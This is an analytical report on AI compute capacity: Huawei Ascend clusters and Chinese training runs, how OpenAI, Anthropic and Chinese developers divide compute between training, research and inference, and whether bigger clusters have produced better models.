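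The run also used a modest amount of computation. The formula *C* ≈ 6*NT* gives about 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a fiftieth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Cunningham assumes 30 per cent utilisation and some time lost to failures, and estimates that the run took about 1.7 million accelerator-days (one chip working for one day), or 33 days on 50,000 chips. Meta's 16,384 H100s could have done the same computation in about 20 days, including interruptions, at the speed they reached when training Llama 3.

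Meituan reports that pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days", which gives a rough idea of how efficient it was. If this means at least 2 million, and each chip has a 910B's 16-bit speed of about 3.8 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, the share of peak speed that did useful work was at most

$$\frac{1.0 \times 10^{25}}{2 \times 10^{6} \times 86{,}400 \times 3.8 \times 10^{14}} \approx 15\%$$

after counting all lost time. For Llama 3 the same figure was more than 34 per cent. Part of the difference may come from the type of model, because mixture-of-experts models usually have lower utilisation. Even so, this suggests that Meituan paid for its use of Chinese chips with a good deal of wasted capacity.

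Meituan's engineers also had to adapt the model and the software to the hardware. They divided the work in six ways and connected up to 48 machines in each superpod, which they say increased training speed by about 30 per cent. They added safeguards to detect random memory errors and ensure repeated calculations gave the same result. They replaced some of the model's calculations with stored patterns, using a block of 135 billion parameters.

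Meituan's account is consistent with what is known of the hardware, as Cunningham concludes, but nobody outside the company has verified it. Meituan has not published the run's duration, utilisation or failure rate. If the account is right, a cluster of tens of thousands of Chinese chips can complete a long training run, which was in doubt a year or two earlier.

### DeepSeek and Z.ai

One reason for that doubt was that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI.

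DeepSeek has since optimised its V4 model, released as a preview in April 2026, to run on Ascend chips. Cunningham cites a Reuters report that Ascend chips were used for some of the model's training, but neither the report nor Huawei's statement seems to make clear which stage. Reinforcement learning is a likely candidate because it consists mostly of generating answers. There is no good public evidence that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Ascend chips.

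According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Cunningham finds the four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference. For training, he estimates that one GB300 does as much as eight to ten of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs or 950DTs, so the 16,000 chips would be equivalent to only about 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

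H100e figures compare chips by rated speed, by which one B300 equals about 3.3 Ascend 910Cs or five 950DTs. If Cunningham's training ratio is right, these figures overstate Ascend clusters' training capacity, relative to Nvidia's newest chips, by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 3. The twelvefold gap between Colossus 2 and VNET's site would then be around thirtyfold or more for training, assuming that VNET has 910Cs. But Cunningham's ratio comes from a model with uncertain assumptions about utilisation and lost time, and no one has published a direct test of the two chips in large clusters.

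Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) has gone further than most independent developers in using Chinese chips. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Ascend chips. It does not give the number of chips or say how this version compared with the others. Triolo thinks Z.ai is more likely to rent Ascend capacity than to operate a whole SuperPoD.

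Z.ai also reportedly has a gigawatt-scale facility with several separate clusters of over 10,000 chips. If so, the site's total power is a poor guide to the largest model Z.ai could train there. A cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910Cs would provide 7,600 H100e and use about 14 MW, or 1.4 per cent of a gigawatt. Z.ai would have to connect dozens of such clusters to use the whole site for one training run.

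### Sugon 8000 and the planned Moore Threads cluster

Sugon 8000, a machine in Zhengzhou with 100,000 AI cards, is the largest domestic cluster whose owner says it is complete. Sugon says all the key components are Chinese, according to Zhang of the news service ECNS. The machine packs 640 cards into each rack, compared with 64 in Huawei's Atlas 950.

Press coverage of the machine doesn't give the type of card or its speed, so there is no reliable figure for its capacity in H100e. The total would be 38,000 H100e if each card matched an Ascend 910B, and 76,000 if each matched a 910C. The true figure could lie outside this range. Sugon designed the machine for high-precision scientific computing as well as AI, and the circuits for high-precision arithmetic are of little use for training language models.

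Sugon has presented mostly scientific results so far. *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026) describes studies ranging from the properties of materials to simulations of celestial bodies. Engineers have adapted more than 300 applications to the machine, and over 20 have run on the full system, which suggests that the network can connect the whole machine for a single job. But many scientific simulations mainly exchange data between neighbouring regions, so they may put less strain on the network than training a language model does.

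The machine is intended partly for large language models, but neither article names one trained on it. Sugon also plans to serve universities, companies and individual users. Unless the government reserves the machine for one developer, it will probably add more to China's general supply of computing than to the size of the country's largest training run.

A second 100,000-chip cluster is only planned so far. Global Times' *Chinese firms plan to build 100,000-GPU AI cluster* (2026) reports that JD Cloud will build it with chips from Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker, but gives no location, chip model or completion date. Moore Threads says it has already deployed clusters of up to tens of thousands of GPUs on a single network. Cunningham estimates that Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, shipped 142,000 accelerators in 2025, so 100,000 chips would be a very large order for such a company.

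The plan fits government policy. In the same week, the industry ministry called for more clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more cards. But Tao warns that many Chinese vendors' systems are still prototypes or small trials, and that a large stated size doesn't show that a company has delivered a system or can run it.

### Memory, defects and software

The shortage of fast memory limits the number of chips suitable for large training runs more than it limits Huawei's total output. Half of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 are 950PRs, which have less than half the memory bandwidth of the 950DT. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's prompt, and Xu describes it as mainly an inference chip.

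Defects make it harder for Huawei to build faster chips. A larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a flaw, and the factories that Huawei can use have more trouble with flaws than Nvidia's supplier does. Epoch thinks this is why Huawei gave the 950 two pieces of about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 in the 910C. Huawei plans to double chip speed in each of the next two generations, mostly by putting more silicon in each package. If one part of such a package fails, more good silicon goes to waste, so low yields would leave Huawei with fewer chips for its clusters.

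Large supernodes also have more parts that can fail. Nvidia had manufacturing problems with servers of 72 chips, and an Atlas 950 has over a hundred times as many. Huawei acknowledges in *Huawei's SuperPoD Portfolio Creates New Option for Global Computing* (2026), a release carried by AAP, that large clusters often have lower utilisation and frequent interruptions. It says UnifiedBus solves these problems, but there is still little evidence from customers.

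Software may be the biggest obstacle for developers who have a choice of chips. Epoch considers Huawei's CANN software years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese developers still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they use through partners abroad. Triolo expects the first users of the Atlas 950 to be Huawei itself, state-backed clouds, telecom operators and laboratories that need Chinese hardware. He thinks companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba will move their main pre-training runs to it only after it proves reliable, or if Nvidia chips become too hard to get. Developers' continued use of Nvidia chips is good evidence of the present gap, because they know their own costs and would benefit from a reliable domestic supplier.

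### Progress in 2026

One argument for Chinese clusters is that they are improving quickly. DeepSeek could not complete its training run on Ascend chips, but Meituan apparently completed one on weaker hardware than the 910C. Engineers also learn from each large run where the software fails. Epoch AI describes how this could become self-reinforcing, with better software attracting more developers, whose work exposes more problems to fix. Epoch thinks this process is only beginning.

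Unlike the 910C, the Ascend 950 supports the 8-bit format that DeepSeek uses to train its models. Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses about a third as much energy per token as the 910C when answering users. This would make it about as efficient as Nvidia's GB300 for inference, though not for training.

Huawei's newer network hardware should use less power and need fewer parts. Huawei has tested a supernode of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, with the components that turn electrical signals into light placed close to the processors. According to TechNode, 5,500 of the new optical units replace 40,000 ordinary optical modules and save more than 550 kW, or about 134 watts per chip. Huawei says the system is available 99.8 per cent of the time and that the first Ascend 960 will arrive in early 2027, ahead of schedule.

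These figures all come from Huawei itself, and some are impossible to interpret. The company claims to have cut daily training failures by 70 per cent and improved utilisation 1.5-fold, but Cunningham points out that it gave no starting point for either.

Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3, which he thinks needed about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The same number of GB300s could do it in about five days. A developer would need the cluster for much longer than the final run takes, because that run may account for a fifth or less of the project's total computation.

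A run as large as Grok 4's, at 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, would be a harder test. At 30 per cent utilisation, Huawei's 256,000-card cluster could finish it in about five months if it never stopped. Cunningham assumes that failures, restarts and other delays take up between 25 and 60 per cent of the time on a large Ascend cluster, which would extend the run to between six and a half months and just over a year. Epoch considers 8.6 months the best length for a training run, which falls within that range, so whether Huawei's cluster can train a model of this size in a reasonable time depends largely on its reliability.

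## How much of a fleet goes to training rather than inference?

OpenAI and Anthropic use between about a quarter and a half of their compute to serve users. Most of the rest goes to experiments and other research. The final training runs for OpenAI's released models accounted for only about 7 per cent of its compute spending in 2024. A country therefore has far less compute available for training than its total, and the same can be true of a giant site.

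### OpenAI's compute in 2024

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024. OpenAI owned hardly any chips then, so its cloud bills cover nearly all the compute it used. The press reported bills of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch guessed that "several" meant two, so it estimated research spending in 2024 at $2 billion. It then combined training and research because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them.

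Epoch estimated the cost of the final training runs separately. The biggest was GPT-4.5's, which it thinks used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, most of the total cost of final runs for all the models OpenAI released in the period.

| Use of compute | Spending in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
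| Other research and development | $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The large middle category includes small runs that test how a method behaves as models grow, synthetic data (text generated by models to train other models), basic research, and models that OpenAI never released. Epoch could not divide it further.

Reinforcement learning counts towards the final run if it helped produce a released model. Epoch assumed that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's early reasoning models took between 1 and 30 per cent as much computation as training the underlying model. Its share of chip time is larger than its share of computation, because chips are less busy when generating attempts than during pre-training.

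These figures are fairly rough. They come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. They also leave out the chips Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, and counting them would raise the share for inference.

The 7 per cent is also an average over a year, while a big run does its computing in a much shorter period. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 103,000 H100e to 386,000 during 2024, so it probably had around 200,000 in the middle of the year. GPT-4.5 would then have occupied between a fifth and a half of the fleet while it was training. Annual spending shares therefore understate how much of its fleet a developer can put into one run.

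### Breakdowns for 2025 and 2026

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) compared the two companies with OpenAI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Final training runs took 22.6 per cent of research and development (R&D) compute spending at MiniMax, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 9.6 per cent at OpenAI.

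A developer that is catching up might need fewer experiments because it can copy what already works. MiniMax's figure is consistent with this, but Z.ai's isn't. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, the share going to final runs falls to about 12 per cent, although that is probably too low because the R&D total still includes work on those models. All these percentages measure spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending.

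The next table compares R&D with serving users. Anthropic's 2025 figures and those for MiniMax and Z.ai come from Epoch AI. Anthropic's 2026 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Serving users | Share serving users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% |
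| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | At most $3.0 billion | At most 34% |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The even split for OpenAI in 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which summarises reported figures. R&D's share may have been larger. TechSpot reports that $10.6 billion of OpenAI's R&D spending went to Microsoft, and that OpenAI's cost of revenue, which includes inference, was $7.5 billion. If all the money for Microsoft was for computing, R&D took nearly 60 per cent of the two combined.

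Anthropic's figures are the most recent and probably the most reliable, because they are based on a prospectus filed with the US market regulator. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* gives the same total of $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure. Paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of that and free users for at most another 7 per cent. The remainder includes both training and the cost of running Claude for Anthropic's own staff, which is inference.

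A year earlier, serving paying customers had taken up to 44 per cent of Anthropic's compute. That share fell even though revenue rose fourteenfold, so a developer's sales are a poor guide to how many chips it needs for serving. Anthropic also says it lacks the compute to meet customer demand. It could have used more of its chips to serve customers, but it gave most of its capacity to R&D.

### The fleet one developer can use

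A developer's fleet is a useful measure that falls between a country's total compute and its largest site. It includes chips at all the developer's sites but leaves out chips that belong to rivals or run unrelated services. One company decides how to use the fleet, so it can move work between sites without negotiating with a competitor.

Chip ownership is a poor guide to how much compute goes to training. According to Epoch AI, five hyperscalers, the large cloud and internet companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. They rent chips to other companies, supply their own laboratories, and run products such as the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements.

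Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which 3.4 million were running. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use its Gemini models. After allowing for this and for Google's other products, Epoch estimates that Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million H100e, less than a third of what Google owned.

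The table gives Epoch's estimates for five American developers. The last two columns use the data behind Epoch's June 2026 chart of the largest sites.

| Developer | Fleet in December 2025, H100e | 90% range | Largest site used | Site as share of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.3–2.2 million | Fairwater Atlanta, 370,000 | At most 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.0–2.5 million | New Albany, 210,000 | 13% |
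| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.8–1.7 million | New Carlisle, 470,000 | 39% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.6–1.6 million | Temple, 170,000 | 17% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.6–0.7 million | Colossus 2, 280,000 | 46% |

OpenAI shares the Atlanta site with Microsoft, so its share is smaller. Meta's share is also uncertain because its Prometheus site had reached 410,000 by mid-January and may have passed Temple before the end of the year.

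Epoch's method differs by developer. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 GW of capacity, which Epoch converted to chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate estimate from OpenAI's cloud spending gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million in the table. For Anthropic, the main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that its rival had 1.4 GW. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on guesses about how their parent companies divide their chips.

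At the end of 2025, OpenAI's fleet was about 1.5 times the size of Anthropic's, although Anthropic had the larger single site. Anthropic is now expanding quickly, partly by renting compute from SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company also plans to set up its own data centres.

SpaceX's rentals also show that a giant site can contain much more capacity than its owner's developers can use. Anthropic has all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Google has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from October 2026, probably equivalent to about 280,000 H100e. If these GPUs are at Colossus 2 and the rental began on time, Google's share would have left at most 1.2 million of the site's 1,475,000 H100e for everyone else in November. Any one user could then have at most ten times the capacity of VNET's site in Ulanqab,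 instead of twelve times, and less after subtracting Anthropic's part.

### Chinese developers' fleets

There are no comparable estimates for Chinese developers, because Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American ones so far. However, the smaller Chinese companies' accounts allow a rough calculation of fleet size. Denain and Wu assumed that an Nvidia H800, which has the same peak speed as an H100, cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. At those prices, MiniMax could have used its total spending to rent 9,000 to 18,000 chips continuously in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai could have rented 15,000 to 29,000 in the first half of the year, not counting hardware it owned. OpenAI probably had around 800,000 H100e in mid-2025, so each of these fleets would have been between 1 and 4 per cent as large.

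ByteDance and Alibaba have far more. Epoch speculates that ByteDance uses all of VNET's Ulanqab site, which would have given it 123,000 H100e at the end of 2025, plus whatever it rents abroad. The known sites only set a minimum. ChinaTalk's central estimate for all Chinese companies together, including smuggled and rented chips, can serve as a maximum. It was 2.8 million H100e, compared with about 2.9 million for OpenAI and Anthropic together.

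### How much national compute is used for training?

The five American fleets add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025, assuming that chips take three months to install. If American companies owned 74 per cent of those, they had about 12 million, and the five leading developers used roughly half of American compute.

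If all five used 50 to 60 per cent of their fleets for R&D, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, that would be 3.1 to 3.7 million H100e, or between a quarter and a third of American-owned compute. If a tenth of that R&D compute went to final training runs, as at OpenAI in 2024, those runs would take about 3 per cent of the American total. The true share could easily be twice as high, but would still be small.

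A similar estimate for China is much less certain. Chinese users were consuming 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. If each model has 30 billion active parameters and uses 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, processing those tokens would take about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. Denain and Wu assume in their main text that reinforcement learning uses 5 to 20 per cent of a chip's 16-bit speed, because so much of it is inference. If the same range applies to serving users, China needed between 0.5 and 2 million H100e for inference. That is between a fifth and most of the compute its companies had at the end of 2025, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether China devotes a larger or smaller share of its compute to training than the United States.

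### Chips for inference and chips for training

Answering a question has two stages, and they need different things from a chip. During prefill the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decoding it writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token it has to read the model's active parameters from memory. One reading can serve several users, if the chip works on their answers together. The time to produce the next token for all of them is roughly

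$$\text{time} = \max\left(\frac{\text{bytes read}}{\text{memory bandwidth}},\ \frac{\text{users} \times 2N}{\text{peak FLOP/s}}\right)$$

The H20 reads memory about as fast as an H100 but does arithmetic at only about 15 per cent of the speed. Suppose a model has 50 billion parameters, all of them active and stored at one byte each, and that both chips read 4 terabytes per second, which is about right for the H20 and slightly high for the H100. Reading the parameters takes 12.5 milliseconds on either chip. The arithmetic for each user takes 0.05 milliseconds on an H100 and 0.34 on an H20.

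| Task | One H100 | One H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Next token for 16 users | 12.5 ms | 12.5 ms |
| Next token for 256 users | 13 ms | 86 ms |
| Chip time to train on a million tokens | 2.5 minutes | 17 minutes |

The chips are equally fast for up to about 37 users at a time. Beyond that, the H20 falls behind because it can't do the arithmetic fast enough, and for training it is nearly seven times slower. These times assume peak speed, and real ones would be longer on both chips.

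The chip also has to store a record of each user's conversation alongside the model and reread it for every token. Long conversations fill the memory, which limits how many users a chip can serve at once. Chips with large, fast memory therefore have an advantage in long conversations, even if their arithmetic is slow.

Training depends much more than inference on arithmetic speed and on the links between chips. Replacing one H100 would take almost seven H20s, and all seven would have to exchange results with the rest of the cluster. A Chinese developer with many H20s would do better to use them for inference and keep its faster chips for updating the model.

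### DeepSeek's site at Ulanqab

Chips that could train a model may still be bought for inference. TechNode, citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users' questions and has no current plans to train on them. They would provide about 81,000 H100e, the same as Epoch's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site. Adding them to China's training capacity would count compute that DeepSeek doesn't currently plan to use for training.

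The site is at Ulanqab, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The data centre would draw about a gigawatt and could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. If each chip used as much power as Huawei's older 910C, the 160,000 chips would need only about 220 MW, leaving most of the site's power for later purchases. DeepSeek has not confirmed any of this. The order equals half of Huawei's expected 950DT production in 2026.

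DeepSeek could still decide to train on its 160,000 Ascend chips, since Huawei designed its largest training system around the same chip. DeepSeek's ability to do so would depend mostly on the network it installs, which the reports don't describe. DeepSeek is also reportedly developing its own inference chip, which might eventually take over serving users and free the Ascends for other uses.

### Moving chips from users to training

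Developers can move at least some chips between uses. Anthropic's prospectus describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", but doesn't disclose how the company divides that resource or how quickly it can change the division. Anthropic's serving share could have fallen simply because most new chips went to R&D, so the fall isn't evidence of quick switching. Its spending on serving customers more than doubled over the year, while its R&D compute grew about fivefold.

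Serving users doesn't have to take up a company's largest site, because their questions can go to any site with room for them. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100e and used perhaps 700,000 for R&D. Its largest site had 470,000. It could in principle have used that whole site for one training run and served its customers from the others, but it would have had to postpone about two-thirds of its other research. OpenAI used about 870,000 H100e for R&D, more than twice the capacity of the Atlanta site. For both companies, the size of the largest site probably limited a single training run more than the need to serve users did.

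The network is a bigger problem for chips at other sites. Inference may need only one server at a time, so the owner of an inference site has no need to pay for fast links between thousands of chips. Pilz and colleagues estimate that an owner could add such links for perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the system's cost, but buying and installing the equipment takes time. Anthropic's shared pool also contains chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which would be hard to combine in one training run.

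Developers also don't control all the chips that run their models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude through their own cloud services, which Epoch AI thinks accounted for about 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models on chips equivalent to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Anthropic and OpenAI may not be able to use these chips for research.

A developer that moves chips it controls from paying customers to R&D has to weigh the lost revenue. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from $2.4 billion of compute for paying customers, or almost $7 per dollar of compute. Moving a tenth of that compute to R&D would have increased its R&D compute by only 4 per cent and could have cost up to $1.6 billion in sales. The loss would probably have been smaller, because Anthropic could have turned away its least profitable customers first.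 Ending free access would have increased R&D compute by up to 11 per cent with no immediate loss of sales, but some free users later start paying.

SpaceX would also lose a lot of rent by taking back chips it has leased out. Google is due to pay it $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or about $4.50 an hour for each H100e. If SpaceX took them back for a five-month training run, it would lose $4.6 billion in rent, plus any penalty for breaking the contract.

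A developer willing to accept any loss could shut down its services entirely. Based on the spending figures above, that would roughly double OpenAI's R&D compute and increase Anthropic's by up to half. MiniMax would gain about 27 per cent and Z.ai only 5 per cent, since they were already using most of their compute for R&D.

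## Has the bigger cluster produced the better model?

The bigger cluster has usually not produced the better model. Within the United States, the developer with the largest site has rarely had the best model. Chinese models have stayed roughly half a year behind American ones, even though the ratio between the two countries' largest sites tripled during 2026. A developer's total compute across all its sites tracks model quality more closely, but the record is short and many of the numbers are guesses.

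### Training compute and scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The table lists leading models from both countries. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI, which labels several of its compute estimates speculative. For Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, the compute is Cunningham's estimate. The scores for K3 and Claude Fable 5 come from an independent blogger, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

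| Model | Release | Training FLOP | Cluster | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US) | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> (speculative) | Undisclosed | 130.0 |
| o1 (US) | December 2024 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Undisclosed | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 (US) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Colossus 1 | 138.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated (China) | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2,048 H800s | 136.5 |
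| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> (speculative) | Probably Colossus 1 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> (speculative) | Undisclosed | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max (China) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> (speculative) | Undisclosed | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Undisclosed | 145.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (US) | November 2025 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 154.0 |
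| Claude Fable 5 (US) | June 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 160 |
| Kimi K3 (China) | July 2026 | 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> (text volume assumed) | Undisclosed | 155.5 (preliminary) |

A model's release date predicts its score better than its training compute does. Kimi K2 Thinking scored six points more than Grok 3 with about an eightieth of the compute, but it came out nine months later. DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 came out within a month of each other and scored about the same, although Grok 3 used nearly 90 times as much compute. This comparison slightly disadvantages Grok 3, because R1 reasons at length before it answers and the version of Grok 3 that Epoch scored probably didn't.

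The estimate for K3 is especially uncertain because Moonshot hasn't said how much text it trained the model on. Cunningham used Meituan's figure of 35 trillion tokens instead. If Moonshot used twice that much text, K3 took twice as much computation as estimated.

### Colossus and GPT-5

The next table lists the largest American site when each leading model came out. Each model had the highest known ECI score at its release, except the last, which led a different ranking in late November 2026. Mythos Preview's score is an outside estimate.

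| Leading model | Developer | Release | Largest US site | Users of that site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | March 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | New Carlisle | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft |
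| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026 | New Carlisle | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Early June 2026 | Prometheus | Meta |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | By late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor |

Only Mythos Preview clearly came from the main user of the largest site. Anthropic also has part of Colossus 2, so the last row is a partial match. Training finishes before release, so it may be fairer to compare each model with the site that was largest some time before its release. A two-month lag adds Fable 5 as a match, but a three-month lag doesn't, because Meta's Prometheus was briefly the largest site in early March. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it trained either model at New Carlisle.

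xAI made the most determined attempt to turn a giant cluster into a leading model. At 35 per cent utilisation, Grok 3 would have taken 100,000 H100s almost four months, and Grok 4 would have taken 200,000 nearly three. xAI must therefore have used most of Colossus 1 for long periods. Grok 3 came out two months after o1 and scored four points less. Grok 4 did better, roughly matching o3, but GPT-5 overtook it four weeks later with about an eighth of the computation, if Epoch's speculative figures are right.

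Colossus helped xAI catch up quickly. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, and two years later it had a model close to the best in the world. But the cluster didn't give xAI a lasting lead. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic, a competitor with higher-scoring models, as the user of Colossus 1. SpaceXAI may still have had a good use for the site, but by then it had a newer and larger one, and renting out the old one brought in money.

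GPT-5 is evidence against judging a developer by its biggest training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely used less computation for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's. Epoch's estimates of GPT-4.5's chips and training time imply that its run used 1.1 to 4.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation, and even the low end is well above the estimate for GPT-5.

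OpenAI could do this because it had found a way to improve models with less computation. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much computation on pre-training as on everything after it. Around September 2024 they learned to train models to reason through problems, and tripling the computation for this later stage became at least as useful as tripling it for pre-training. Epoch estimates that the new methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on refinement to match a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to refine.

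OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the problems to train on and the compute for the necessary experiments. Competition also mattered. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You says he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

Although GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, Epoch thinks its total development compute was probably higher. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose sharply from 2024 to 2025. In this case, then, the developer's total research compute is a better guide than its largest run. Epoch also expected the shift to a smaller final run to be temporary, with GPT-6 needing more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published a figure to check this against.

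### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates of the lag measure how long ago American models reached the level of the best Chinese model now. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, did this for DeepSeek's V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and for GLM-5.2, Z.ai's newest model at the time (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026). scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's lag on the ECI and on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. The most recent figure is Epoch's, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

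| Chinese model | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at each date, 2023–2025 | ECI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's tests | About 6 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 months |
| GLM-5.3, compared with Claude Opus 5.5 | Epoch's comparison | 6–7 months |

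The estimates for K3 differ because the two indexes reward different skills. Artificial Analysis gives 58 per cent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which are among K3's strengths. The ECI gives models more credit for doing well on benchmarks it estimates to be harder.

The main contrary reading comes from Stanford's AI Index. According to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), it put the gap between the two countries' top models at just 2.7 per cent. But a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability. CAISI assumes that the chance of a model with ability θ solving a task of difficulty δ is

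$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

and estimates both numbers from the test results. By this method, GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If V4 solves 95 per cent of the problems in an easy test, GPT-5.5 should solve 99.6 per cent, a difference of less than five points. In a harder test where V4 solves half, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent.

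CAISI's results show this pattern. GPT-5.5 and V4 scored within three points of each other on school mathematics competitions. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 scored 44. V4 also did much better on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, where it was only about two months behind. CAISI's estimate of eight months is more credible because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results.

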